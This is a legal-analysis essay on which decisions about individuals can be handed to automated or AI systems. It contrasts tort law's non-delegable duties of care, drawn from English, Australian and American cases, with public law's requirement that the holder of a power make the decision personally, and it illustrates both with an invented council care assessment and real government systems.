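# Which Decisions About Persons Can Be Delegated to AI Systems: The Test of Non-Delegable Duties

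## Decisions about persons and the two meanings of a non-delegable duty

In law, a non-delegable duty is a responsibility that people or organisations keep even when they give the work to somebody else. English judges have used the idea since at least 1861, and courts have applied it to employers, hospitals and schools. A related idea in public law stops officials from passing on powers that a statute gives to them in particular. Both matter more now that councils, government departments, insurers and employers use software in decisions about who gets care, a visa, a job or a home. Lawyers describe both as limits on delegation, but the first, *retained responsibility*, allows someone else to do the work while the person or organisation that delegated it remains liable for its being done properly. The second, *personal performance*, requires the person or body that holds a power to make the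 decision, and a decision by anyone else is invalid.

An invented case will help to distinguish the two meanings. Ms Pike is fifty-eight, has multiple sclerosis and lives alone. Her council in England pays for a carer for 30 hours a week. This year the council has bought an assessment system from a private firm. A council officer visits Ms Pike, asks a set list of questions about washing, dressing, eating and getting about, and types in the answers. The system returns a figure of 18 hours. The officer, who has many other cases that afternoon, clicks "approve". Three weeks later, at an hour when the carer would previously have been there, Ms Pike falls on the way to the bathroom and breaks her hip.

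Australia has a real system close to this. Its Integrated Assessment Tool uses an algorithm to turn an assessor's answers about an older person into a level of government-funded home support. In internal papers that the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law, officials explain that a human "assessment delegate" decides the level under the Aged Care Act. The same papers include an instruction that assessors "should not use the override function" to move someone from one ongoing level of home support to another. At a Senate inquiry into the tool, the independent senator David Pocock asked the department what the point of the assessors was if they could not override the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

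### Decisions, systems and the people around them

A decision about a person is a determination that changes an identified individual's rights, benefits, treatment, liberty or opportunities, such as the cut to Ms Pike's hours. A forecast of how much home care the whole borough will need next winter may shape many later decisions, but it is not itself a decision about a person because it does not identify anyone. Scores and recommendations are less clear-cut. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, gave two British examples in a lecture to government lawyers (Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*): a Home Office tool that graded visa applications by risk, and an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions used to choose which benefit claims to investigate. A risk grade matters because an official acts on it, even though the grade itself does not refuse anyone a visa. The term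 *automated decision system* therefore has to cover software that produces a score or recommendation as well as software that produces the final answer. The firm that builds such a system is its developer, and the council that uses it on Ms Pike is the deployer.

Her 18 hours could have come from three kinds of software. The simplest applies fixed rules, giving points for needing help to get out of bed or to eat and using a table to convert the points into hours. Somebody wrote that table and can point to the line that took away the twelve hours. The second kind is a trained model, which a developer trains on thousands of past assessments until its outputs match the hours that the assessors gave. As Sales points out, even the programmers may be unable to foresee or explain a particular result. The newest kind is an agent built on a language model, the technology behind chatbots. It could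 read the officer's notes and the hospital letters, look up the council's policy, write the assessment and enter the figure. An agent can also give reasons on request, but someone would still have to check that those reasons are the ones that produced the figure.

Older kinds of automated decision-making also cause legal trouble. Most automated decision-making in the Australian federal government consists of fairly simple rules, such as a formula for a rate of payment, according to a passage from the Attorney-General's Department in the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's review, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that averaged welfare recipients' incomes to recover supposed overpayments, relied on simple arithmetic, yet a royal commission found that it did not comply with the income rules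 in the social security legislation.

People can have one of three roles in any of these systems. A human *in the loop* takes part in each decision before it takes effect. A human *over the loop* monitors the system's overall performance, perhaps through monthly figures, and steps in when something looks wrong, but takes no part in individual cases. When the human is *out of the loop*, the system's results take effect and nobody monitors its overall performance. Ms Pike's officer is in the loop, since no letter would have gone out without the click. Whether the click amounted to *meaningful* involvement depends on whether the officer had the authority, competence, information and time to change the figure.

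Nobody has a good count of how many decisions governments now make this way, partly because official inventories list uses of AI rather than decisions. The US Office of Management and Budget listed 3,611 uses at 56 federal agencies for 2025, up from 1,757 a year before, and 445 of them were labelled "high-impact", according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report. The total also includes many systems that make no decisions about people, and even some high-impact entries, such as a Department of Veterans Affairs tool for summarising clinical data, contribute to decisions only indirectly.

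In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) identified 64 federal statutes with provisions for automated decisions, and 23 agencies with authority to use them. Four of those agencies disclosed in their mandatory public information that they did so, and none had published a policy on it. Many of the other 19 may have had nothing to disclose, since an agency with authority to automate decisions does not necessarily do so, although the OAIC found outside evidence of likely use at two of them. For English councils the best guide is the Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025), a survey that only a third of councils answered. Of the respondents using or exploring AI, 44 per cent had turned to it in adult social care, and 68 per cent were paying outside suppliers for it or were in the process of buying it.

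### The law of tort and the law of public decisions

A tort is a civil wrong, separate from breach of contract, for which a court can order the wrongdoer to pay damages. The most common is negligence, in which the injured person must prove that the defendant owed her a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so harmed her. As a rule the carelessness must be the defendant's own. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the leading English case on non-delegable duties, Lord Sumption gave the UK Supreme Court's main judgment and recognised one true exception, vicarious liability. It requires an employer to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. For example, if a carer on the council's staff carelessly drops Ms Pike while lifting her, the council must pay her damages.

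Vicarious liability does not normally cover independent contractors, who are hired for a job but are neither employees nor in a similar position. If the council hires a plumbing firm to mend a pipe at its offices and the plumber floods the shop next door, the shopkeeper must normally sue the plumber. A non-delegable duty of care makes the hirer liable in some of these cases. A defendant under such a duty must take care itself and also ensure that whoever does the work takes care, and it is in breach if they do not. Whether the same holds when software does the work is a harder problem. It is also far from certain that Ms Pike could sue over her hip at all, because English courts hesitate to award damages for the careless use of a statutory function, but this section assumes that she can in order to compare the two rules.

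Administrative law deals with public bodies in their public capacity. To cut someone's care, a council needs a statutory power, meaning authority under an Act of Parliament. The Act will usually identify who holds that power and set conditions on its use. A person affected can ask a court for judicial review. The judge considers whether the council stayed within its power, followed a fair procedure and reached a conclusion that a reasonable authority could reach. As Sales explains, the judge does not typically consider whether 18 hours was the right answer.

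If the council fails on one of these points, its decision is usually invalid. The court quashes it, so it has no legal effect, and the council has to decide again. The council may properly arrive at 18 hours the second time. Ms Pike would ordinarily receive no compensation, because acting unlawfully in this sense is not in itself a tort. Judges can also refuse a remedy for good reason, and Sales foresees awkward choices where a court finds a fault in one person's case and the same system has already produced thousands like it.

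### Retained responsibility and personal performance

The vocabulary makes the two rules easy to confuse, and judges have sometimes confused them. In *Commonwealth v Introvigne* (1982), the High Court of Australia held the Commonwealth liable for an injury at a school that New South Wales ran on its behalf. Justice Mason wrote that "Neither the duty, nor its performance, is capable of delegation". Taken literally, that would have made it improper to let New South Wales run the school, but the court did not hold that it was. Lord Sumption quoted the passage in *Woodland* but was more careful in his own account, writing that "The work required to perform such a duty may well be delegable", while the duty itself stays with the party that owes it.

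Someone who retains responsibility for a duty may even be required to delegate the work, which could never happen if the duty had to be performed personally. In a 1938 coal-mining case, which the UK Supreme Court also relied on, Lord Macmillan said that a mine owner without technical qualifications must leave technical management to an agent. The owner remains answerable for the miners' safety, however good the agent.

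| | Retained responsibility | Personal performance |
|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | Escaping liability by handing over the work | Letting anyone else make the decision, however well they make it |
| What follows from breach | Damages for the injury | Invalidity: the decision has no legal effect |
| Who can complain | The injured person to whom the defendant owed the duty | Anyone with a sufficient interest in the decision, usually the person it concerns |
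| What cures the problem | Careful work beforehand, compensation afterwards | A fresh decision by the right person, or a change in the law about who may decide |

One can tell which rule applies by imagining that the delegate does the job perfectly. If the complaint would remain, it is about personal performance; otherwise, it is about retained responsibility.

A hospital may hire a self-employed surgeon to remove a patient's gallbladder. Nobody expects the hospital's board to perform the operation, and the patient has no grounds for complaint if it goes well. If the surgeon is careless, the patient can sue the hospital, which cannot defend itself by showing that the surgeon had excellent references. Lady Hale explained in *Woodland* that a hospital which has undertaken to care for a patient does not discharge that responsibility simply by choosing people who appear competent. The surgeon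 may have to reimburse the hospital under a contract between them, but that contract does not affect the patient's claim.

Suppose a judge who finds sentencing a strain pays a retired colleague to do it. The colleague is more experienced, reads the whole file and arrives at exactly the sentence the judge would have passed. The sentence is still invalid. It would be odd to ask whether the colleague took reasonable care, and compensating the prisoner would not remedy this; only a sentence from a judge with authority in the case would.

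The surgeon and the judge differ more in what each has been entrusted with than in their professions. A judge can properly let a clerk look up the law and can read a probation officer's report before passing sentence, because the duty of personal performance covers the decision and not the preparatory work. Sales notes that courts have allowed decision-makers to take advice as long as the adviser does not in effect dictate the result. That qualification matters a great deal when the advice comes from software. A judge who reads a risk score and then thinks about the sentence has taken advice, but one who passes whatever sentence the score indicates has arguably done much the same as the judge who paid a colleague. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because both sign the same order.

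The same test separates Ms Pike's two grievances. Suppose 18 hours was a sound assessment and her fall was bad luck that any careful assessor might have failed to prevent. A claim in negligence then fails, but she can still object that the officer never decided anything, if the Act required the officer's own decision. Suppose instead that the officer ignored the screen, spent a morning on the file, misread a hospital letter and settled on 18 hours. The right person has now decided, so an objection on the ground of delegation fails. The carelessness remains, and if the council owed her a duty of care it has to answer for the hip. (She might also have other grounds for judicial review, such as a failure to consider relevant evidence.)

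### Two ways to regulate automated decisions

Legislators who worry about automated decisions have tended to use one of two tools, each of which follows one of these rules. A law that makes deployers liable for their software's mistakes follows retained responsibility. Under such a law, the council may automate all of home care, but it must pay when careless automation hurts someone. The council then has a financial reason to test the system before buying it and to insist that the developer share the cost of failure.

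Human-in-the-loop laws resemble duties of personal performance. They require a person to take part in the decision, however accurate the deployer's system has been. But a statute that gives a power to a named official excludes other humans as well as machines, whereas a human-in-the-loop law generally allows any suitable person to take part. The penalties can also differ, since European data protection law provides for fines and compensation when its rules on automated decisions are broken. Even so, the objection behind a human-in-the-loop law is essentially the same as the objection to the hired judge, that the wrong kind of decision-maker made the decision.

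Confusing the two tools causes practical problems. Liability would help pay for Ms Pike's broken hip but would not give her an officer who considers her case. A human-in-the-loop law would give her an officer, but if the officer agreed with the software and both were wrong, she would not be compensated under that law alone. Officials often defend the human in the loop as a safeguard against error, which is the concern of retained responsibility, and their argument then depends on whether people do catch the errors. Taylor Fry, a firm that reviewed the trial data behind Australia's aged-care tool, treated the possibility that a human would still make the final funding decision as an important consideration in its opinion. That opinion, given before the restriction on overrides, expressly left open whether the system could perform well enough without a human.

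A promise of human involvement can also be true and mean very little. The agency that runs Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, says in *a new way of planning* that "Plans will always be approved by real people". According to an internal briefing seen by Guardian Australia (2025), a computer program would generate the plans and staff would have no discretion to amend them. If both accounts hold, a trained person will approve every plan without being able to change it. Someone who can give only one answer is not deciding, so this looks very weak as personal performance, although it would pass on the narrowest reading of "human in the loop".

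### Lawful and legitimate decisions

The discussion so far concerns whether a decision is *lawful*, meaning that the decider had the power to make it and used that power as the law requires. Here, a decision is *legitimate* if someone could justify it to the person it affects with reasons that address her situation. Decisions are often both, but the law can authorise a process that is hard to justify to the people who go through it.

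Australia's aged-care tool may be an example. The health department's officials reason that a delegate must classify people according to the criteria, methods or procedures that the rules prescribe. If the rules validly prescribe the algorithm, a delegate who accepts its result is doing what the law requires. On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, nevertheless found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The report raised concerns that assessors cannot change results even when they judge them clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. An ombudsman cannot quash a decision, so the finding does not change the legal position.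 But it lends weight to an older person's possible complaint that the only professional who met her thought the result was wrong and could not change it.

A decision can also be unlawful but largely justified to the person it affects. Suppose the Act reserves Ms Pike's case to the director of social services, but a junior officer with no authority visits her twice, listens to her, explains the cut in a letter that she finds hard to fault, and signs it. The decision is unlawful, yet Ms Pike has had most of what she could reasonably ask for. She can still object that this officer had no business deciding her case. Having the right decider is part of justifying a decision to somebody, but probably not the largest part.

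Sales gives several reasons, of varying strength, for thinking that a human decider matters to legitimacy. He mentions research linking people's acceptance of official decisions to how fair they think the procedure was, but people may accept a courteous process that wrongs them and resent a sound one that takes away twelve hours of their care. He also objects that models which predict from past behaviour do not account for a person's capacity to change, which is a serious objection in parole cases but a weak one when the case concerns multiple sclerosis. The argument that best fits Ms Pike's case is that there is value in having a fellow human being listen to her, and by that standard the officer who clicked "approve" did little better than a machine would have done.

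Automation has some advantage here too. Sales credits it with consistency, and an officer's whim is hard to justify to anyone. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that judges who cannot assess the substance of an expert agency's technical decision can still insist on genuine reasons and a full record of the evidence, and suggests that people could demand the same of AI systems. Caputo is discussing the governance of AI itself, where the audience for the reasons is mostly other experts. Ms Pike would need reasons she could understand and contest, and someone with the power to restore her hours if she was right.

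## Which duties of care stay with the person who hires someone else

In tort law, retained responsibility is the exception, and judges have had to explain why a hospital that hires a surgeon stays responsible but a council that hires a plumber does not. The ordinary rule goes back to *Quarman v Burnett* (1840). Two women owned a carriage and hired horses and a driver from a stable keeper. The driver left the horses unattended, and they bolted and caused an accident. The court did not hold the women liable, because the driver was the stable keeper's servant, not theirs.

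The rule usually makes sense. A contractor runs its own business, chooses its own methods and can include the cost of insurance in its price. A hirer who has chosen the contractor with care has usually done all that anyone could reasonably ask. If the hirer was careless, for example by hiring a roofer who was plainly drunk, the hirer is liable for that carelessness in the usual way.

Lord Blackburn, a judge in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, did the most to establish the exception. In *Dalton v Angus* (1881), a contractor's digging removed the support from a neighbour's building. Lord Blackburn accepted the ordinary rule but held that people whose project carries a legal duty cannot get rid of that duty by hiring someone else to perform it. He applied the same reasoning to a duty of care in *Hughes v Percival* (1883), where a builder working on the defendant's house cut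 into the wall it shared with the house next door, and both houses partly collapsed. The defendant had to see that whoever worked on the wall used reasonable skill and care, though he did not have to guarantee that the wall would survive.

### Hazards and relationships

Later judges developed this idea in two ways. One line of cases concerns dangerous work, especially in or near a public place. In *Penny v Wimbledon Urban District Council* (1898) a contractor left a heap of soil unlit on a road, and in *Honeywill and Stein v Larkin Brothers* (1934) photographers set fire to a theatre curtain with magnesium flash powder. In both cases the hirer had to pay. In the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland* decision, Lord Sumption called this class of cases "large, varied and anomalous" and doubted its distinction between ordinary and extraordinary hazards. In 2008 the Court of Appeal had already limited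 the *Honeywill* principle to work that is exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take.

In the other line of cases, the duty comes from a relationship that existed before anyone was careless, such as that between a hospital and its patient. The defendant must protect a particular group of people from particular risks, which goes beyond everyone's duty not to injure others. *Hughes v Percival* belongs partly to both lines, since cutting into a shared wall is risky, but the defendant's duty arose because he and the claimant were neighbours. The relationship cases matter more for decisions about individuals, because the person is usually already a patient, pupil, employee or client of the organisation that decides.

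### The swimming lesson in Woodland

On 5 July 2000 a ten-year-old girl from Whitmore Junior School went with her class to a public pool in Basildon for a swimming lesson during school hours. A class teacher came with them, but a swimming teacher and a lifeguard took charge of her group in the water. Essex County Council, which was responsible for the school, did not employ either of them but had hired Beryl Stopford's business, Direct Swimming Services, which provided them. Somebody noticed the girl "hanging vertically in the water". She survived with a serious brain injury.

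Her lawyers argued that the council was liable if the swimming teacher or the lifeguard had been negligent, even though the council did not employ them. A High Court judge threw that argument out before trial and the Court of Appeal agreed by a majority, but in 2013 the UK Supreme Court unanimously restored it. Lord Sumption set out five features that mark the relationship cases:

1. The claimant is a child or a patient, or for some other reason depends especially on the defendant for protection. Lord Sumption thought that prisoners and people in care homes would probably qualify.
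2. Before the accident the claimant was already in the defendant's custody, charge or care, and a court can infer from this that the defendant took on a positive duty to protect her. Usually the defendant also has some control over her. A pupil has to get into the pool when a teacher tells her to.
3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant does the work itself or uses employees or outsiders. Neither the girl nor her parents chose Mrs Stopford.
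4. The defendant has handed over a function that is an integral part of its positive duty, and the contractor has taken over the defendant's care of the claimant for that purpose. Swimming was part of the school's teaching, and the people at the poolside were in charge of the children.
5. The contractor was negligent in performing that very function.

The Supreme Court had no findings of fact before it, so it decided only that the council would be liable if the contractors had been careless. At a trial in 2015, Mr Justice Blake found that they had been careless.

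Lady Hale tested the result on three imaginary pupils who are hurt in identical careless lessons. Amelia attends an expensive private school, which has promised in a contract to take care of her. Belinda's school uses swimming teachers on the council's own staff, so the council is vicariously liable. Clara's small state school hires a contractor. Without a non-delegable duty, Clara would be the only one who could not sue her school, and Lady Hale doubted that an ordinary person would see why. Lord Sumption added that, until recently, councils had employed most of the people who now do such work under contract, and had been liable for their negligence.

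The fifth feature excludes *collateral negligence*, which is carelessness during the job but not in the task the defendant had a duty to perform. In *Padbury v Holliday and Greenwood* (1912), a subcontractor's workman fitting windows put a tool down on a sill, and it fell on a passer-by. The main contractor was not liable. Lady Hale said a school's duty would not cover a careless ice-cream seller whom pupils meet on an outing. She thought it would not normally cover a bus driver either, but might if the school had undertaken to provide transport and had left the driver in charge of the children.

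A second limit is that a defendant whose duty was only to *arrange* a service is not liable for the provider's negligence. In *Myton v Woods* (1980), an education authority was not liable for the negligence of a taxi firm it had hired to take children to school, because its statutory duty was to arrange and pay for the transport, not to drive anyone. In *A v Ministry of Defence* (2004), which concerned hospital care for soldiers' families in Germany, the trial judge found no sound basis for thinking that the army provided the treatment rather than arranged it, so the ministry was not liable for the hospital's negligence. The Court of Appeal reached a similar result when a hospital sent a tissue sample to an outside laboratory for someone who was not under the hospital's care.

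It can be hard to tell which side of this line a service falls on. If a carer from a private agency, rather than the council's own staff, drops Ms Pike, a court could decide her claim either way. She depends on the help, did not choose the agency, and is in the carer's physical charge when she falls. But the Care Act 2014 allows a council to meet someone's needs by arranging for another person to provide the service, which looks more like the taxis in *Myton*. In *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council* (2017), the Supreme Court declined to hold that councils have a non-delegable duty for the daily care that foster parents give, although it found the council vicariously liable for the foster parents' abuse.

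### The Australian cases

Lord Sumption took much of his account from Australia, where the High Court had been addressing the problem since *Introvigne* in 1982. In that case, a boy was swinging on the rope of a flagpole when part of it fell on his head. Justice Mason explained why a school authority should have a heavier duty than other defendants by pointing to the immaturity of pupils and "their propensity for mischief". Two years later, he stated a general test in *Kondis v State Transport Authority*, where a railway worker was hurt when the driver of a hired crane dropped a metal pin. The duty arises when a defendant has undertaken the care, supervision or control of a person or her property, or is so placed as to assume a particular responsibility for their safety, and in either case the person affected might reasonably expect due care.

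*Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994) extended that test to dangerous activities on land. Contractors were welding in the port authority's building when a fire broke out and destroyed a large quantity of frozen vegetables that another company was storing there. The majority treated the authority's control of the premises, together with the company's vulnerability, as enough to make the duty non-delegable, although the authority had no custody of the company. *Burnie* uses one idea to explain both duties based on hazards and duties based on relationships, which English judges have kept separate. The idea has limits, and in *Leichhardt Municipal Council v Montgomery* (2007) the High Court refused to hold a council liable under a non-delegable duty for a contractor's careless work on a footpath.

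A school's non-delegable duty makes it liable for a teacher's carelessness, but in *New South Wales v Lepore* (2003), which concerned sexual assaults by teachers, four of the seven judges held that such a duty does not extend to intentional crimes. Chief Justice Gleeson feared that extending it would create a liability wider than vicarious liability, which requires the wrong to fall within the course of employment. Justices Gummow and Hayne thought it would make a school its pupils' insurer, liable whether or not it could have prevented the harm.

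On 11 February 2026 the High Court of Australia overturned *Lepore* in *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026). In 1969 a Catholic priest who taught scripture at a state school invited boys to his house on Friday nights, gave them alcohol, and sexually assaulted AA, who was thirteen. AA first won his case in vicarious liability. Then the High Court confirmed in *Bird v DP* (2024) that vicarious liability requires an employment relationship, and AA accepted that this part of his judgment could not stand. *Lepore* ruled out his only other argument, so he could succeed only if the court abandoned it. Five judges did so, and Justices Steward and Gleeson dissented (Panagoda and Gorman, 2026, *High Court expands institutional liability for historic child abuse*).

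In their joint judgment, Chief Justice Gageler and Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones reasoned that negligence is conduct that falls below a standard, not a state of mind, so a delegate who deliberately injures a child has necessarily failed to take reasonable care of her. The liability is therefore not absolute, they reasoned, because somebody must still have fallen short of reasonable care and the kind of harm must have been reasonably foreseeable. They also rejected the idea that institutions can do nothing to protect themselves, citing Justice McHugh's list in *Lepore* of steps a school authority can take, such as making unannounced inspections and forbidding teachers to see a pupil alone. Justice Edelman added that the old rule was incoherent, because it made a school liable if its delegate deliberately destroyed a child's belongings but not if the delegate deliberately hurt the child.

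The judges who found for AA did not agree on how far the duty extends. Under the joint judgment, it covers a child under a priest's care, supervision or control because the priest was purportedly performing a priestly function, wherever that happens. Justice Edelman dealt more narrowly with child parishioners in the priest's house. Justice Steward accepted the general test from *Kondis* but found that the diocese had no such duty. Kerley (2026), in *The post-AA landscape*, writes that it is not yet clear when courts will find a duty. But the decision matters to organisations that work through people they do not employ. Kennedys' *Scope of Non-Delegable Duties of Care Refined*, a law firm's commentary, describes it as a possible alternative route to institutional liability now that *Bird* has narrowed vicarious liability.

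Relying on a non-delegable duty reduced AA's award from A$636,480 to A$335,960. Under such a duty, the diocese is liable for its own failure to ensure care, so the High Court of Australia did not attribute the priest's intention to it. The diocese therefore benefited from a New South Wales statute that caps damages except against intentional wrongdoers.

### The American categories

American courts recognise more exceptions and have organised them by type. The usual starting point is the Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and academics, publishes and that courts often adopt. The Restatement (Second), from 1965, gives the ordinary rule in one section and then spends about twenty on exceptions. Some cover the hirer's own negligence, such as choosing an incompetent contractor, and are not really exceptions. The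 rest, which it treats as non-delegable duties, include:

- work that carries a "peculiar risk" unless someone takes special precautions, and abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting
- work on highways and in other public places
- precautions that a statute or regulation requires
- the upkeep of equipment that threatens serious injury if it is badly maintained
- certain duties of landowners and landlords
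- services that people accept in the reasonable belief that the hirer is providing them.

The Restatement (Third), in its 2012 volume on this subject, keeps most of these categories but classes the liability as vicarious and treats the phrase "non-delegable duty" as misleading. Australian law takes the opposite view, that the hirer breaches a duty of its own. The classification often doesn't affect the outcome, but AA would have received A$300,520 more if the diocese's liability had been vicarious.

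In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a California driver, Ms Rath, hit another car when her brakes failed. A mechanic had overhauled them badly about three months earlier, but she had no reason to suspect it. Chief Justice Roger Traynor refused to make drivers liable for every brake failure, but he held that the duty to keep brakes in working order, which California's vehicle code placed on Rath, was non-delegable. She therefore had to pay for her mechanic's negligence, though she would have owed nothing if nobody had been negligent. Traynor reasoned that an injured person should be able to recover from the one whose activity caused the harm, whether an employee or a contractor did the work. The other driver was not in Rath's care and had no earlier relationship with her, so the claim would have failed the *Woodland* test.

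*Kleeman v. Rheingold* (1993) is closer to *Woodland*, even though nobody suffered a physical injury. A woman hired a New York law firm to sue her doctor. With only days left before the legal deadline, the firm hired a process-serving agency to deliver the court papers. The agency's server left them with the doctor's secretary, which did not count as proper service. The court dismissed the case, and by then it was too late to start another. The client sued the law firm, which argued that it was not liable because the agency was an independent contractor. New York's highest court rejected that defence because delivering the papers was an integral part of the job she had hired the lawyers to do, and she could not be expected to know or care whom they used for it. The judges admitted that there were no clear criteria for identifying non-delegable duties, and relied partly on the familiar test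 of whether a responsibility is "so important to the community" that nobody should be able to transfer it.

### Dependence and control over the claimant

Judges most often justify the duty by the claimant's dependence on the defendant. For example, parents must by law see that their children are educated, but they have no practical way to check a lifeguard's training. Dependence alone, however, would extend the duty too far. A pedestrian walking under scaffolding depends just as completely on the people who put it up, and Chief Justice Gleeson said in *Lepore* that it was difficult to see which relationships involving vulnerable people would fall outside the duty. Justice Edelman of the High Court of Australia called vulnerability a slippery concept and pointed out that a stranger has no positive duty to a child crossing a road, however vulnerable she is. Under the joint judgment in *AA*,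 vulnerability is necessary but not sufficient, so there must also be a reason why this particular defendant should protect the claimant.

Control over the claimant is the best candidate for explaining why a duty stays with the hirer. It looks odd at first because people normally answer for what they can control, and a school does not control how a swimming contractor watches the water. Lord Sumption conceded that the defendant is liable without this kind of control. Economists and judges influenced by them have pressed the point. In *Anderson v. Marathon Petroleum* (1986), the American judge Richard Posner explained that hirers are ordinarily not liable for a contractor's negligence because they do not supervise the details of the work and so are not well placed to prevent it. If that is right, making the hirer pay may add lawsuits without adding much safety.

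A school that controls a pupil takes away ways she could otherwise protect herself. She cannot refuse a swimming lesson, leave when it looks badly run or pick a different teacher. The school can still check qualifications, set the number of lifeguards and end the contract, so it has more influence over her safety than she does. The argument is strongest for prisoners and schoolchildren, and weaker for an adult patient who can go to another hospital.

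Parents are harder to explain by dependence or control. A small child is almost wholly dependent on its parents and under their control, yet parents are not normally liable when a swimming instructor they have chosen is negligent. Lord Sumption replied that schools provide a service through paid professionals, whereas parental care is unpaid and rests on an intimate relationship. The joint judgment in *AA* adds that an institution takes charge of a child for a purpose of its own, such as carrying out a statutory function or spreading a religion. That seems a fair distinction, but it means that dependence and control do not decide these cases unless we also consider what the defendant has taken on.

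Neither reason depends on the delegate being human. Both concern the claimant's position in relation to the school or hospital, and a pupil is no freer to leave the pool when a camera system replaces the lifeguard. The wording of the tests fits software less easily, since Lord Sumption wrote of delegation to a "third party" and the High Court of Australia defined a delegate as a "person" performing a function for the duty-holder. The reasons for the doctrine do not settle whether software can fit those words or, if it can, what would count as carelessness.

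### A responsibility undertaken

Lord Sumption's explanation relies on an analogy with contract. Someone who contracts to do work carefully normally promises that whoever does it will be careful, and a state school provides much the same service as a private one without charging a fee. Justice Edelman goes further and traces the whole doctrine to undertakings. He quotes an example from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, of a carpenter who need not start work on another man's house but, once he has started, cannot abandon it with the roof open to the weather.

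Jonathan Morgan (2015), in *Liability for Independent Contractors in Contract and Tort*, rejects both the idea of an assumed responsibility and the analogy with contract, arguing that there is no easy parallel between contract and tort. Lord Sumption's judgment in *Woodland* gives Morgan some support, because it says that a court may "impute" the assumption of a duty to the defendant. If Essex never said that it would answer for its contractors, the judges decided that it should, and they still need to give a reason. Glanville Williams, a Cambridge legal scholar, made a similar complaint in a 1956 article, criticising earlier judges for asserting that some duties were non-delegable without explaining why.

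Justice Edelman answers that courts routinely infer what people have undertaken from their words, conduct and position, in contract as well as tort, and that doing so is no more fictional here. A hospital that admits a patient leads her to expect treatment, not just an introduction to a surgeon. This argument is persuasive for hospitals and schools, which offer the public a service in their own name. But it also lets institutions reduce their responsibility by changing what they offer. Morgan contrasts *Woodland* with *A v Ministry of Defence*, where the ministry had closed its own military hospitals and transferred patients to German ones. The families needed treatment as much as before, but the ministry now only arranged it.

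Unlike dependence and control, an undertaking can also depend on who or what the delegate is. If a hospital tells patients plainly that a machine will read their scans, it might be taken to promise careful reading by whatever means, or only access to a machine. The first interpretation fits better with *Woodland*, in which the council's duty was to have lessons "carefully conducted and supervised" by whomever it engaged. A court would still have to decide what patients could reasonably have understood, and the answer may vary between services.

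### Danger and importance

Exceptional danger is a different kind of reason for a non-delegable duty, because the duty then protects strangers as well as people in the defendant's care. Someone who orders blasting beside a road creates the risk for their own benefit, so they should not be able to pass the responsibility to a contractor. The usual objection is that ordinary negligence law already takes account of danger, since reasonable care means more care when the work is riskier. For this reason, Lord Sumption said that a non-delegable duty cannot depend simply on the degree of risk. Judges have also struggled to say which activities are dangerous enough to create such a duty. Flash photography was held to qualify in 1934, and driving with worn brakes qualifies in California.

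Posner offered a better defence in *Anderson*, which is that the greater the danger, the more reason there is to give everyone involved an incentive to prevent it. A hirer who cannot supervise blasting can still choose to use a mechanical digger or leave the rock where it is. That defence works for a small class of very dangerous activities, whether a person or a machine does the work. Applying it to the assessment of a care package would be a stretch, however serious an error might be, because the danger there comes from the claimant's needs and not from an unusual hazard the council has created.

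Importance to the community, the formula in *Kleeman*, is the weakest of the reasons for keeping a duty with the hirer. Nearly everything that hospitals, lawyers and councils do is important, so the formula cannot separate the duties that stay with the hirer from those that do not. The decisions do not fit it either. Hospital treatment for a soldier's child is at least as important as the delivery of legal papers, yet the Ministry of Defence was not liable and the New York lawyers were. The formula is more useful where a legislature has chosen which duties stay, as in *Maloney*, where the vehicle code put the duty on particular people. Even then, a judge must decide whether the statute requires those people to ensure that care is taken or only to take care themselves.

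Importance is also the reason for non-delegability most likely to be confused with a requirement of personal performance. The court in *Kleeman* held lawyers responsible for whoever delivered their papers, without requiring them to deliver the papers themselves. Calling a responsibility too important to transfer can still suggest that the right person must do the work, and in some settings that the person must be human.

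### Contractors who cannot pay

The last, practical reason is that without a non-delegable duty an organisation could hand its riskiest work to a firm with no money or insurance, leaving the injured person with a worthless claim. Williams thought the person at fault should be liable. He observed that contractors "are often far wealthier than their employers", and doubted that the occasional insolvent contractor was a serious enough problem to justify such complicated rules. Lady Hale replied for the UK Supreme Court that his argument hardly fits a world in which large organisations may outsource their responsibilities to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance.

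Economic work supports each of them in part. Alan Sykes, in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984), showed that if both sides can pay and can bargain cheaply, it matters little which of them the law makes liable, because the contract price will adjust. This supports Williams, since an extra defendant then mostly adds legal costs. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains that someone who cannot pay for a large loss has too little reason to prevent it or insure against it, because they stand to lose only a small sum. Making a solvent hirer liable can correct this if the hirer can choose safer contractors or insist that they insure. A law requiring contractors to carry insurance would also secure compensation, perhaps more simply.

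Morgan accepts that there is a case for making hirers liable now that businesses and public bodies outsource so much, but wants judges to acknowledge openly that this is vicarious liability for independent contractors. He notes that the Court of Appeal in *Woodland* considered the insurance arrangements while the Supreme Court ignored them. His criticism is strong, because a contractor's inability to pay damages has nothing to do with whether the victim is a child or ill. A healthy adult run over by an uninsured courier has a claim as worthless as Clara's. If insolvency were the real reason for the duty, Lord Sumption's first two features would be hard to explain. Insolvency works better as a supporting reason. Where an institution already has someone in its care, the risk that a contractor cannot pay is one more ground for refusing to let the institution pass on its responsibility.

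This reason is stronger when the delegate is not human. A contractor with little money can be sued and may have some insurance, but software has no assets and, under present law, cannot be a defendant. The injured person would have to seek compensation from the deployer or from the developer, whose contract with the deployer she has probably never seen. The threat of damages can influence only the people who build the software, buy it and decide how to use it.

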